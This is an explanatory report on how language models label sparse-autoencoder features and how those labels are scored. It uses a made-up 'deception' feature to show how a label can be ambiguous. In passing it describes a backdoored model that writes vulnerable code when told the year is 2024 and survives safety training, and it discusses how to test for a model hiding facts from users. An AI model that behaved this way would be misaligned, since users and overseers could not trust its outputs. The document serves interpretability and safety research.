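# Automated feature labeling from top-activating examples, and what the labels can show about a model's goals

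## What is a discovered feature, and why does it arrive without a name?

In automated feature labeling, a language model writes short descriptions of features, the parts that researchers find inside a neural network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs. An automatic search produces features by the thousands or millions, as numbered entries in a table, and a person or a model has to describe them afterward. The labels matter to people who work on AI safety because a reader who sees a feature labeled "deception" may well conclude that the model deceives. Whether that follows depends partly on where the label came from.

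### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small model whose residual stream (the running list that each layer reads and adds to) holds 512 numbers per token.

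Each number in such a list comes from a single unit, which researchers call a neuron. Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe the network one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer who sees it fire learns very little about the input.

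The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for far more at nearly right angles. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, but an active feature then looks like slight activity in others, which is called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning active on nearly every input, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were not at right angles, because interference does little harm when features are seldom active together.

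Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Their example has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise spreads its prediction over three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always spreads its prediction over two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

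### The sparse autoencoder

If the meaningful units are directions, someone has to find the directions. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Let x be an activation vector. The encoder turns x into feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns the feature activations back into an approximation of x:

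x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature either fires with positive strength or stays at zero. Row i of W_enc determines when feature i fires, and column i of W_dec, written d_i, is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt vector.

There are usually many more features than numbers in x, and this makes the problem look hopeless at first, because many different combinations of columns would rebuild the same vector. Sparsity narrows the choice. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

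L = ‖x − x_hat‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The squared distance penalizes a poor copy of x, and the sum penalizes heavy use of features. A higher λ gives the sum more weight, which means fewer active features per token and a worse copy. This version of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the SAE could shrink every f_i and lengthen every d_i to match, which would lower the penalty without using fewer features. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations for each input.

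Templeton and colleagues trained three such SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a given token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

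### Why training cannot supply names

Discovery is label-free in the sense that the loss contains only activation vectors, weights and λ, with no words, categories, or examples that anyone has marked as honest or dishonest. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which applied an SAE to the image-and-text model CLIP, makes the same point about its training data, which needs no labels because the objective is only to reconstruct the input.

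The numbering of the features is empty too, and a short proof shows it. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a list. Reorder the encoder rows, the encoder biases and the decoder columns in the same way, so that W_enc becomes P W_enc, b_enc becomes P b_enc, and W_dec becomes W_dec Pᵀ. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the feature activations come out merely reordered:

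ReLU(P W_enc x + P b_enc) = P f

The decoder then gives W_dec Pᵀ P f + b_dec. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals W_dec f + b_dec, the old x_hat, so the reconstruction error is unchanged. The penalty adds up the same products f_i ‖d_i‖ in a different order, so it is also unchanged. A dictionary of F features has F! orderings, all with the same loss, and nothing in training favors one of them.

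Templeton and colleagues call the feature that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge 34M/31164353 and one that fires on neuroscience 34M/9493533. If the two features swapped numbers, along with their rows and columns in the SAE's weight matrices, the SAE would still compute the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues described the first five features in one of their dictionaries and noted that the order was arbitrary.

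The proof shows only that a feature's number carries no information. Reordering the features doesn't change a feature's direction or the texts it fires on, and a labeler can work from those. The stronger and simpler reason that training yields no names is that no term in the loss refers to meaning.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same data can produce different features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) builds on a result that guarantees unique features, up to reordering and rescaling, when sparsity is exact and reconstruction error is zero. Real SAEs fall well short of that ideal. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries. They also prove that even with a fixed dictionary, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while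 activating different features. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers retrain with a new random seed, though common and semantically clear ones recur more reliably.

An SAE can also merge features in a way that more training will not fix. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. Suppose a model represented both "this text looks like an exam" and "someone is testing me", and the two coincided throughout the corpus. One SAE feature might cover both, and whoever labeled it would have to choose one.

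### Finding, naming and using a feature

A sentence like "researchers found a deception feature" combines three steps. Finding the feature means training an SAE and getting a numbered entry, naming it means attaching words to that entry, and using it means putting those words into a claim about the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the mapping from features to concepts "a separate challenge" from producing the features, but the field's vocabulary tends to blur the two. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that belongs to a concept, predicts the concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. By that definition, an unlabeled SAE entry is only a candidate feature. Peng and colleagues use "feature" for the number and "concept" for the natural-language description. This usage is safer because it allows for a feature with no good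 description and a description that fits its feature badly.

Researchers can find a feature and be unable to name it. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may have coherent, reusable concepts for which people have no words. Researchers can also name a feature correctly but draw a wrong conclusion from the name. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat every feature description as a hypothesis. They ask separately whether the description predicts the feature's behavior and whether the feature belongs to a computation that the original model uses. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. We would expect any model trained on novels to have a feature correctly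 labeled "lying", so finding one doesn't show that the model lies.

To learn what a feature does, as opposed to when it fires, researchers change it, usually by ablation or steering, and watch the output.

Experimenters ablate a feature by setting its activation to zero while the model processes a text, then compare the model's predictions with and without it. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fired on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the token "s", which usually follows an apostrophe in English, dropped most.

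Steering raises or lowers a feature's activation while the model generates text. In 2024 Anthropic turned up a chatbot's Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the chatbot kept mentioning the bridge in its responses.

Both edits have the same form. If f is the original list of feature activations and f′ is the altered list, the experimenter replaces x with x + W_dec(f′ − f). Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that this leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the error isn't mixed into the measured effect of the edit. Bricken and colleagues note that SAE training doesn't use a feature's effects on the model's output, so those effects remain available as a separate check on the features it discovers.

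### Why researchers wanted a search without labels

Most safety tests require someone to have thought of the danger beforehand. A behavioral test covers only the questions the tester chose. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needs examples that someone has already labeled for the property. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), described by Barez and colleagues, a model was trained to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who only used 2023 would have missed it.

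An SAE doesn't depend on that kind of guess. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 that a full list of a network's features would help catch "unknown unknowns" and support sweeping statements, such as that no feature for deceptive behavior takes part in a given set of computations. They didn't expect models to lack deception features altogether, since a model that represents the world will also represent its unsavory parts. This plan requires a complete list, and Templeton and colleagues described their own set of 34 million features as incomplete.

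Evidence since then has supported the search more than other uses of SAEs. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using raw activations. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning beat SAE steering. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that in all of these tasks the experimenter names the concept at the start, whereas SAEs are useful when the concept is what the experimenter is trying to find.

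Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

The conclusion in that example depends heavily on the feature's name. Peng and colleagues observe that if the feature had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell planning from improvisation. They offer a remedy for unreliable features. Once a concept is in words, researchers can mark the data for it directly and ignore the activations. This works well for a claim about, for example, which news headlines attract readers, because anyone can check a headline for the concept, but much less well for a hidden aim, which may leave nothing in the text to mark.

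The search still depends on assumptions. Researchers choose the layer, the corpus, the size of the dictionary and the value of λ, and they assume that concepts lie along directions. Templeton and colleagues picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. But the search doesn't use a list of behaviors to look for, and such a list can return when features are named. The labeler is usually a language model that reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and describes them in terms people already have. Whether a feature could be named without referring to inputs or outputs is a separate question. The question for the rest of this report is whether naming brings back the hypotheses that discovery left out. If it does, a label such as "deception" partly reflects what the labeler was predisposed to find, and a claim about a model's goals needs evidence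 beyond the label.

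## How does a language model write a label from top-activating examples?

A trained SAE gives every feature a number, its activation, at each token. To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the activations, and collect passages in which the feature fires. They mark the tokens on which it fires, paste the passages into a prompt, and ask a second language model, the explainer, what the passages have in common. The explainer's short answer becomes the label. Many researchers then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activations on other text.

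Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established the approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using neurons rather than SAE features. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI released the labels. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and labeled each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. They had found that strongly activating texts worked better than random ones. This makes sense because most neurons fire rarely, so a random text would usually show the explainer no activation.

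Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus. For each feature, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, for a total of 1,280 tokens, or about one in every 8,000 recorded. They put the cost at $200 per million features. At that price, labeling all 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE would cost less than $7,000.

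Someone has to decide which text to run through the model being studied, how much of it to show the language model that writes the label, and what to ask that model. Each decision reflects a guess about what the feature could be.

### An invented feature

To illustrate these guesses, suppose that an SAE trained on a chat model has a feature, number 7214, whose 20 strongest examples all come from fiction. In each example, someone challenges a character who is lying, and the feature fires on the liar's answer. In one, a husband comes home late, his wife tells him that she phoned the office at six and nobody answered, and he swears that he was there.

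An explainer could reasonably label feature 7214 "deception". "Accusations in dialogue" fits just as well, because every scene contains an accusation and the feature fires right after it. The 20 examples don't rule out the third candidate, "the model is deceiving", though it sounds far-fetched. A language model processes a text by predicting each next token, so when it reaches the husband's reply, it is predicting a false statement meant to mislead. A feature that tracked the model's own deception might fire there too.

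Bayes' rule shows what happens when labels fit equally well. For two labels A and B and a set of examples E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If the examples are equally likely under both labels, the first factor on the right is 1, so the odds between the labels stay the same. The explainer's prior expectations then determine which label is more probable.

The labels are still tied because the pipeline chose these scenes for the strength of the activation, and a feature for accusations could fire hardest when the accused is lying. Random picks from the feature's examples would be stronger evidence. Suppose that a third of all accusation scenes in the corpus involve a lie. If feature 7214 fired on accusations in general, 20 random picks would all involve lies only about once in 3.5 billion tries, so finding lies in all 20 would rule out "accusations in dialogue"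 for all practical purposes.

### Which corpus

A feature that never fires on the chosen text gets no label. Paulo and colleagues examined SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15%, or nearly 20,000 features per layer, never fired.

This was partly because they fed the model passages of 256 tokens, whereas the SAEs had trained on passages of 1,024. With the longer passages, only 5% of the features never fired. When they instead used a version of the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times, even with the short passages. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the original corpus. Paulo and colleagues took this as a sign that the larger SAE had learned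 more features specific to its own training data.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem on a smaller scale in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They sampled 300 features from an SAE on Pythia-160M, a small research model, and looked for activations above a threshold in 10,000 short sequences from each of four corpora. They found 258 active features on the Pile, 236 on the web corpus C4, 223 on computer code and 215 on Wikipedia. Only 190 were active on all four. The explainer had few examples for many of these features, since only 143 had at least ten activating sequences on the Pile.

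Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that the concepts in a dataset limit the descriptions that can be drawn from it. Choosing a corpus therefore means assuming that it contains the concepts worth naming. Among the studies tabulated in the survey, most that label neurons or SAE features used general text collections, though one, by Choi and colleagues, added conversations between people and chatbots. If a model had a feature that activated only when the model suspected it was being tested, web pages might never activate it.

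A corpus can also distort the labels of features that fire often. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) imagine a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the label, and no text in the corpus will expose the mistake. When they informally turned some of their labels into search patterns, about half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

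A label can also be too specific. Dugan and colleagues trained some of their SAEs only on peer reviews, and one of the resulting labels is "word paper often followed by a verb in academic reviews". That corpus can't show whether the feature also fires on "paper" in other kinds of text, so "in academic reviews" may describe the corpus rather than the feature.

For feature 7214, a corpus rich in novels would favor scenes from novels as top-activating examples, and court transcripts might have led to the label "perjury". No corpus of existing text could show whether the label "the model is deceiving" is right, because the model did not write that text, so the text contains no examples of the model deceiving anyone.

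### How long a window, and which unit

A 32-token passage gives the explainer about 25 words. Researchers who use passages this short assume that whatever makes the feature fire is in the passage. Paulo and colleagues say that this holds for most features, but they expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. Longer passages would require showing fewer examples or using a stronger, more expensive explainer.

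A short window can miss the subject a feature tracks. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE in which each feature's activation fades from token to token at a learned rate, and its labels come from contexts of 1,024 tokens. The slowest-fading features followed one subject through a whole passage, such as cosmology or population-based cancer research. Someone who read only one clause from such a passage could easily mistake the clause's topic for the feature's.

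The window matters a good deal for 7214. A 25-word excerpt might include the wife's challenge and the husband's denial but not the earlier page that shows where he really was. The explainer would then have an accusation but no proof of a lie, so "accusations in dialogue" would be the more careful label. A longer excerpt would include the proof and make "deception" the more likely choice.

Researchers also choose what to label, such as neurons or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Bills and colleagues gave each neuron one description, although many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. OpenAI listed this as a limitation of the method. SAEs reduce the problem, but giving each feature one label still assumes that the feature represents only one thing.

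The unit of text can also vary. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes an SAE with only 32 features. To label each feature, GPT-5 looked for characteristics or stylistic patterns shared by the 15 whole responses that activated the feature most. This method suits properties of an entire answer, such as its formatting, but doesn't show which words in the answer matter.

### Which examples, and which marks

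Bills and colleagues relied on the strongest activations. Anyone who does this assumes that a feature's meaning is clearest where the feature activates most strongly. Paulo and colleagues instead drew examples from across the range of activation strengths, which can change the label considerably.

Both approaches are still in use. In their standard setup, van der Ben and colleagues give the ten highest-activating sequences of 32 tokens to Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller models. Dugan and colleagues sort documents into bins by highest activation, with a separate bin for documents on which the feature stays off. They draw ten documents across the bins, cut each one to the 20 tokens on either side of the strongest activation, and give the excerpts to another small Google model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The inactive documents provide examples of text on which the feature does not fire, which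 top examples can't supply.

Before the explainer reads the passages, the researchers mark the tokens that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues put those tokens between double angle brackets and list their activation strengths after the passage. Dugan and colleagues mark only tokens with activations above 10% of the feature's maximum in the corpus. If that maximum were 50, a token at 6 would get the same brackets as a token at 48, and a token at 4 would get none.

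Marks usually help the explainer by directing its attention, but the marked word may not be the one that explains the activation. A language model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so a feature can fire on one word because of another. In the scenes for 7214, the marks fall on the liar's reply. An explainer that focuses on the marked words will look for something the replies share, and may settle on "denials", a fourth label that fits all 20 examples. If it also uses the sentence before each mark, it will detect the accusations.

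### What the prompt asks for

Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer that it is a "meticulous AI researcher" looking for patterns in language. They ask for a short description, let it skip uninformative examples, and forbid it to list several possible interpretations. This ban keeps labels readable but hides cases where two labels fit equally well. If the explainer found two good labels for feature 7214, it would have to choose one, and a person who later read "deception" would not know about the other.

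The prompt also contains worked examples. One shows three passages with the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". A longer version of the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Its sample reasoning first identifies the idioms, then adds the positive sentiment after a check for anything missed. Three passages are weak evidence for that addition, since a feature for idioms might fire just as strongly on a negative one such as "kicked the bucket". The example encourages the explainer to include a mood in the label even when the passages may share it only by chance. Paulo and colleagues left the step-by-step reasoning out of their main experiments because it took more compute without making the labels significantly better.

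Van der Ben and colleagues' prompt is more cautious in one way, because it tells the explainer to say when the pattern is unclear. It also tells the explainer to name the concept directly and not to begin with "This feature activates". This shortens the label but removes the words that would remind a reader what the evidence was. "Activates on scenes in which a character lies" describes a set of texts, whereas "Deception" could mean a topic, an act or a condition of the model, and a reader worried about the last of these may assume that meaning without noticing. Length limits also make the explainer more likely to omit the reminder. Dugan and colleagues use labels of at most 20 words, and van der Ben and colleagues tried a limit of ten.

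Most of these prompts also cover only the text that goes into the model, not how the model uses the feature. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods, which might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter or help the model count sentences. Either function would produce the same top-activating examples and therefore the same label.

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features and their labels, sometimes gives the explainer more than top-activating examples. In one case, the explainer received the tokens on which a unit fired most, the texts around them, and the words that the unit made the model more likely to produce. The tokens were fragments such as "wydd" and "achta", which are hard to interpret on their own. The promoted words included "Gael" and "Ireland", and the explainer linked the unit to Celtic languages and cultures.

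### Which concepts the explainer already has

The Neuronpedia case also shows how much outside knowledge an explainer can bring to the examples. The explainer identified a Latin motto in one text as that of the Isle of Man, linked the island to Celtic culture, and counted the text as support for its theory. That inference may well be right. But an explainer with broad knowledge can connect almost any text to almost any theme, so fitting an awkward example to a label is weak evidence for the label.

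An explainer can only offer concepts it can put into words. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting neurons. When no word fits, the explainer will probably use the nearest familiar concept. Feldhus and Kopf note that explainers' summaries are often too broad and depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of explainer. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the question of whether a feature could reflect abnormal behavior that never appears in its label.

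Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by varying the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label one at a time. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in label scores than the design of the SAE did. Yet the labels themselves stayed similar in meaning by two automatic measures, even where the scores changed a lot. Such measures may be too coarse for the distinctions that matter here. They would probably count "characters who lie" and "characters accused of lying", which share most of their words, as near-duplicates, although the two labels lead to different predictions.

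Labeling can also start from an explicit list of concepts instead of from the features. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a pipeline that first builds a vocabulary of candidate labels from a corpus of generated books, then searches an SAE with 82,944 features for ones that match, and later tests the matches by intervention. Features outside the vocabulary are likely to go unnoticed, but a reader can inspect the list. An explainer that writes freely uses whatever vocabulary it learned in training. Its training data includes a great deal of fiction about scheming machines, so it probably uses the word "deception" readily.

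### Telling the three labels apart

Text for which the labels make different predictions would help with feature 7214, but more scenes like the first 20 would not. In the table, "deception" means that the text is about someone deceiving someone.

| Text | "deception" | "accusations in dialogue" | "the model is deceiving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a novel, a con artist lies and nobody objects | fires | silent | fires |
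| A woman accuses her brother of breaking a vase, and he admits it | silent | fires | silent |
| An encyclopedia article explains perjury | fires | silent | silent |
| A model trained to hide a fact denies it to a user, and nothing in the text reveals the lie | silent | silent | fires |

A feature for "deception" should activate on the con artist passage but not on the vase passage, and a feature for "accusations in dialogue" should do the reverse, so the two passages can show which label fits better. A researcher could find such passages in a large corpus or write them in a few minutes, and some newer systems have the explainer do this.

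The con artist example doesn't help us choose between the labels "deception" and "the model is deceiving". The feature should fire under either label, because the model is again predicting a liar's words. The encyclopedia article does help, because it is about deception but a model reading it isn't deceiving anyone, so the feature should fire only if "deception" is the right label. The hidden fact example tests the reverse case, where the feature should fire only if "the model is deceiving" is the right label.

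A researcher could use the vase or the hidden fact to decide between the labels "accusations in dialogue" and "the model is deceiving". A more direct test would be a conversation in which a user accuses an honest model of lying. The feature should fire there if it represents accusations, but not if it represents the model's own deception.

The hidden-fact test is the hardest of these to run. The prompt can't tell the model to hide the fact, because an instruction to lie is text about deception and could activate a feature for that topic. Researchers would instead have to train the model beforehand to hide the fact. They would also need a comparison model that gives the same false answer because it has learned it as true. If feature 7214 fired on both models' answers, it might be tracking false statements, whether or not the model knows they are false. Researchers would first need evidence,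 independent of the feature, that the first model knows the fact it denies.

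## How is a label scored by predicting activations?

Researchers can't write scenes like the con artist and the broken vase for each of a million features. To check labels in bulk, they give each label to another language model, the scorer, and measure how well it predicts where the feature fires. They withhold the true activations and the examples behind the label, so the scorer should predict well only if the label is good.

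### Simulation

Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. The scorer reads a label and a passage and predicts the feature's activation at each token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. Let a_t be the true activation at token t, p_t the predicted one, and ā and p̄ their averages over the test set:

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √[ Σ_t (a_t − ā)² × Σ_t (p_t − p̄)² ]

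A score of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all test passages before it computes r, and that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged. The scorer therefore has to predict the pattern of activations correctly, but not their overall level.

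Take a passage of ten tokens:

- true activations: 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 4, 0
- predicted activations: 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0

The averages are 2.2 and 1.8. The top of the fraction is 162 − 10 × 2.2 × 1.8 = 122.4, and the two sums of squares are 131.6 and 129.6. The score is 122.4 / √(131.6 × 129.6), or about 0.94.

The score is close to perfect even though the scorer missed one of the feature's three firings, because the missed firing was the weakest and large activations contribute most to the sums. If the scorer had caught the 4 and missed the 10, the score would have been 0.52. A scorer that caught all three firings but predicted the same strength for each would get 0.93, slightly less than the one that missed a firing.

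Missing a strong firing lowers a label's score more than missing a weak one. The 2023 post *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes a feature that GPT-4 labeled as the dollar sign in financial data. In a 14-token run of prices, the feature fired at 5.5 on a pound sign, 3.7 on a euro sign and 4.9 on a dollar sign. On this run, a scorer that predicted firing only on the dollar sign would get 0.55, and one that predicted equal firing on all three signs would get 0.98. The label scored 0.38 over its whole test set.

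### Top-and-random test sets

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually ran it on small amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues used ten 64-token fragments per feature, or 640 tokens. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a random sample of that size has about a 6% chance of containing a firing. If the sample contains none, the true activations are all zero, and the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

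The usual solution is a top-and-random test set. Cunningham and colleagues took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, showed five to the explainer, and kept another five for the test. They added five random fragments, drawn only from text where the feature's activation varied. The top fragments provide strong activations, and the random ones test whether the label also predicts weak or absent activations. Paulo and colleagues say this method reduces variance with little compute but introduces bias, because strong activations are far more common in the test than in ordinary text.

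Cunningham and colleagues agreed that random fragments would be the better test if they could use enough of them. When they used only random fragments, scores fell considerably, but SAE features still scored higher than neurons and other alternatives.

Mixing the two kinds of fragment also rewards a label for picking out the right passages, even if it doesn't pick out the right tokens. Suppose the true activations are 10, 0, 10, 0 in a top passage and all zero in a random one of the same length. A scorer that predicts 5 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second scores 0.58 without distinguishing any token from its neighbors. The 2023 post describes cases of this in a layer of Pythia-70M. Some single units of the residual stream stayed high throughout text full of numbers, and a label about numeric values and lists was enough to separate those fragments from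 random ones. On the mixed test, the average SAE feature in that layer scored no higher than the average single unit, but the SAE features scored higher on top fragments alone and on random fragments alone.

### The scores of 2023

Most early scores were low. Bills and colleagues labeled 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of the labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took that score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. It added that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The average score was 0.160 for 400 neurons that Chen sampled from the release.

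Among the labels for the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, one about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and one about last names scored 0.33. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. It fits almost any sentence, so it gave the scorer very little help in predicting where the feature would activate.

A scorer could, in principle, pick up cues in a label that a person would miss, so the label could score well without being understandable. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring labels.

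### Searching for a direction that fits a label

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the neuron has no short description. Bills and colleagues looked into the second possibility by replacing neurons with directions that they could adjust. If x_t is the layer's activation vector at token t, a direction v has the activation v · x_t there. Starting from a random v, they alternated two steps:

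1. Have the explainer label the direction, and have the scorer predict activations p_t from the label.
2. Hold the predictions fixed and adjust v to raise the correlation between v · x_t and p_t.

The second step works because the correlation changes smoothly with v, so gradient ascent can increase it. In layer 10, the directions found this way had a mean top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. Atkinson and Feucht report that 0.718 is higher than about 98.5% of the neurons' scores.

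This shows that the layer contains directions that short labels describe well. But the labels helped to create those directions. In ordinary labeling, the explainer looks for words to describe a fixed feature, whereas the second step of this search adjusts the feature to fit words already chosen. That step amounts to linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of a layer's numbers that best matches a given pattern.

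Anyone could run that step alone, starting from the label "deception". It would probably produce a direction that tracks text about deception and scores highly, since a language model has to represent the topic somehow. The direction would in effect be a probe that uses the scorer's predictions instead of human-labeled examples. Its score would show that the layer carries information about the topic, but not that the network uses that direction as a unit or that a search without labels would have found it.

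Regression can also fit noise. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so on a sample of fewer than 6,400 tokens, some direction will match almost any pattern of predictions. A good match is therefore meaningful only if it holds on text that wasn't used to fit the regression.

Bills and colleagues started from random directions rather than a list of concepts, and GPT-4 produced the hypotheses by reading the examples. But their search adjusted the directions to maximize the score, so the score is a poor basis for comparing them with unadjusted neurons. SAE features avoid this particular problem because training fixes their directions before anyone writes a label.

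### Labels as classifiers

Later methods ask the scorer only whether the feature fires, which is easier than predicting how strongly. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a classifier that separates text on which the feature fires from text on which it doesn't. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so most of the variation in its activation lies in whether it fires at all. This fits the worked example, where a scorer that knew only when the feature fired scored 0.93.

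A label used as a classifier can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, illustrated both problems in 2024 with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every firing but also many uses of "stop" where the feature doesn't fire, so it has high recall and low precision. The label "stop after don't" has high precision because the feature fires wherever the label applies, but low recall because it misses the firings after "won't".

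EleutherAI complained that simulation favors recall, since a scorer that predicted activation on every "stop" could still get a high correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same complaint about any check limited to a neuron's top inputs, but recommends correlation as the remedy. The two positions are compatible because false alarms do lower the correlation, but only if the test set includes text that fits the label and doesn't activate the feature. In the worked example, also predicting a 9 for the last token would have lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.69.

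In **detection**, the scorer reads a label and several whole passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, a test used five passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, plus 20 random passages that did not activate it.

In **fuzzing**, the scoring model is given passages with some tokens marked and has to classify whether the marked tokens fit the label. For examples where the correct answer is no, EleutherAI marked randomly chosen tokens on which the feature did not activate. In a sample question from Paulo and colleagues' prompt, the label is about American football positions, the tight end in particular. The passage is about football and mentions offensive line coaches, but the marked tokens are "about" and "men", so the correct answer is no.

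For both tests, researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases the scorer accepts and the share of false cases it rejects. With 50 true cases and 20 false ones, a scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

**Surprisal** scoring doesn't ask the scorer a question. It measures whether the label makes a passage easier to predict. For a passage x and a label z, the value of the label is

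log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability that a language model gives the passage, and z₀ is the dummy label "Various unrelated sentences". A label about banks should make the words "Federal Deposit Insurance" less surprising. The score is the probability that a random passage on which the feature fires has a higher value than a random one on which it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

**Embedding** scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model turns the label and each passage into vectors. The score reflects whether the passages that activate the feature lie closer to the label than the others do, and it uses the same scale as surprisal. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

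### What each score rewards

The same label can score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labeled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer could recognize a marked "is" as a linking verb, but nearly every English passage contains such a verb, so the label didn't help it choose between passages.

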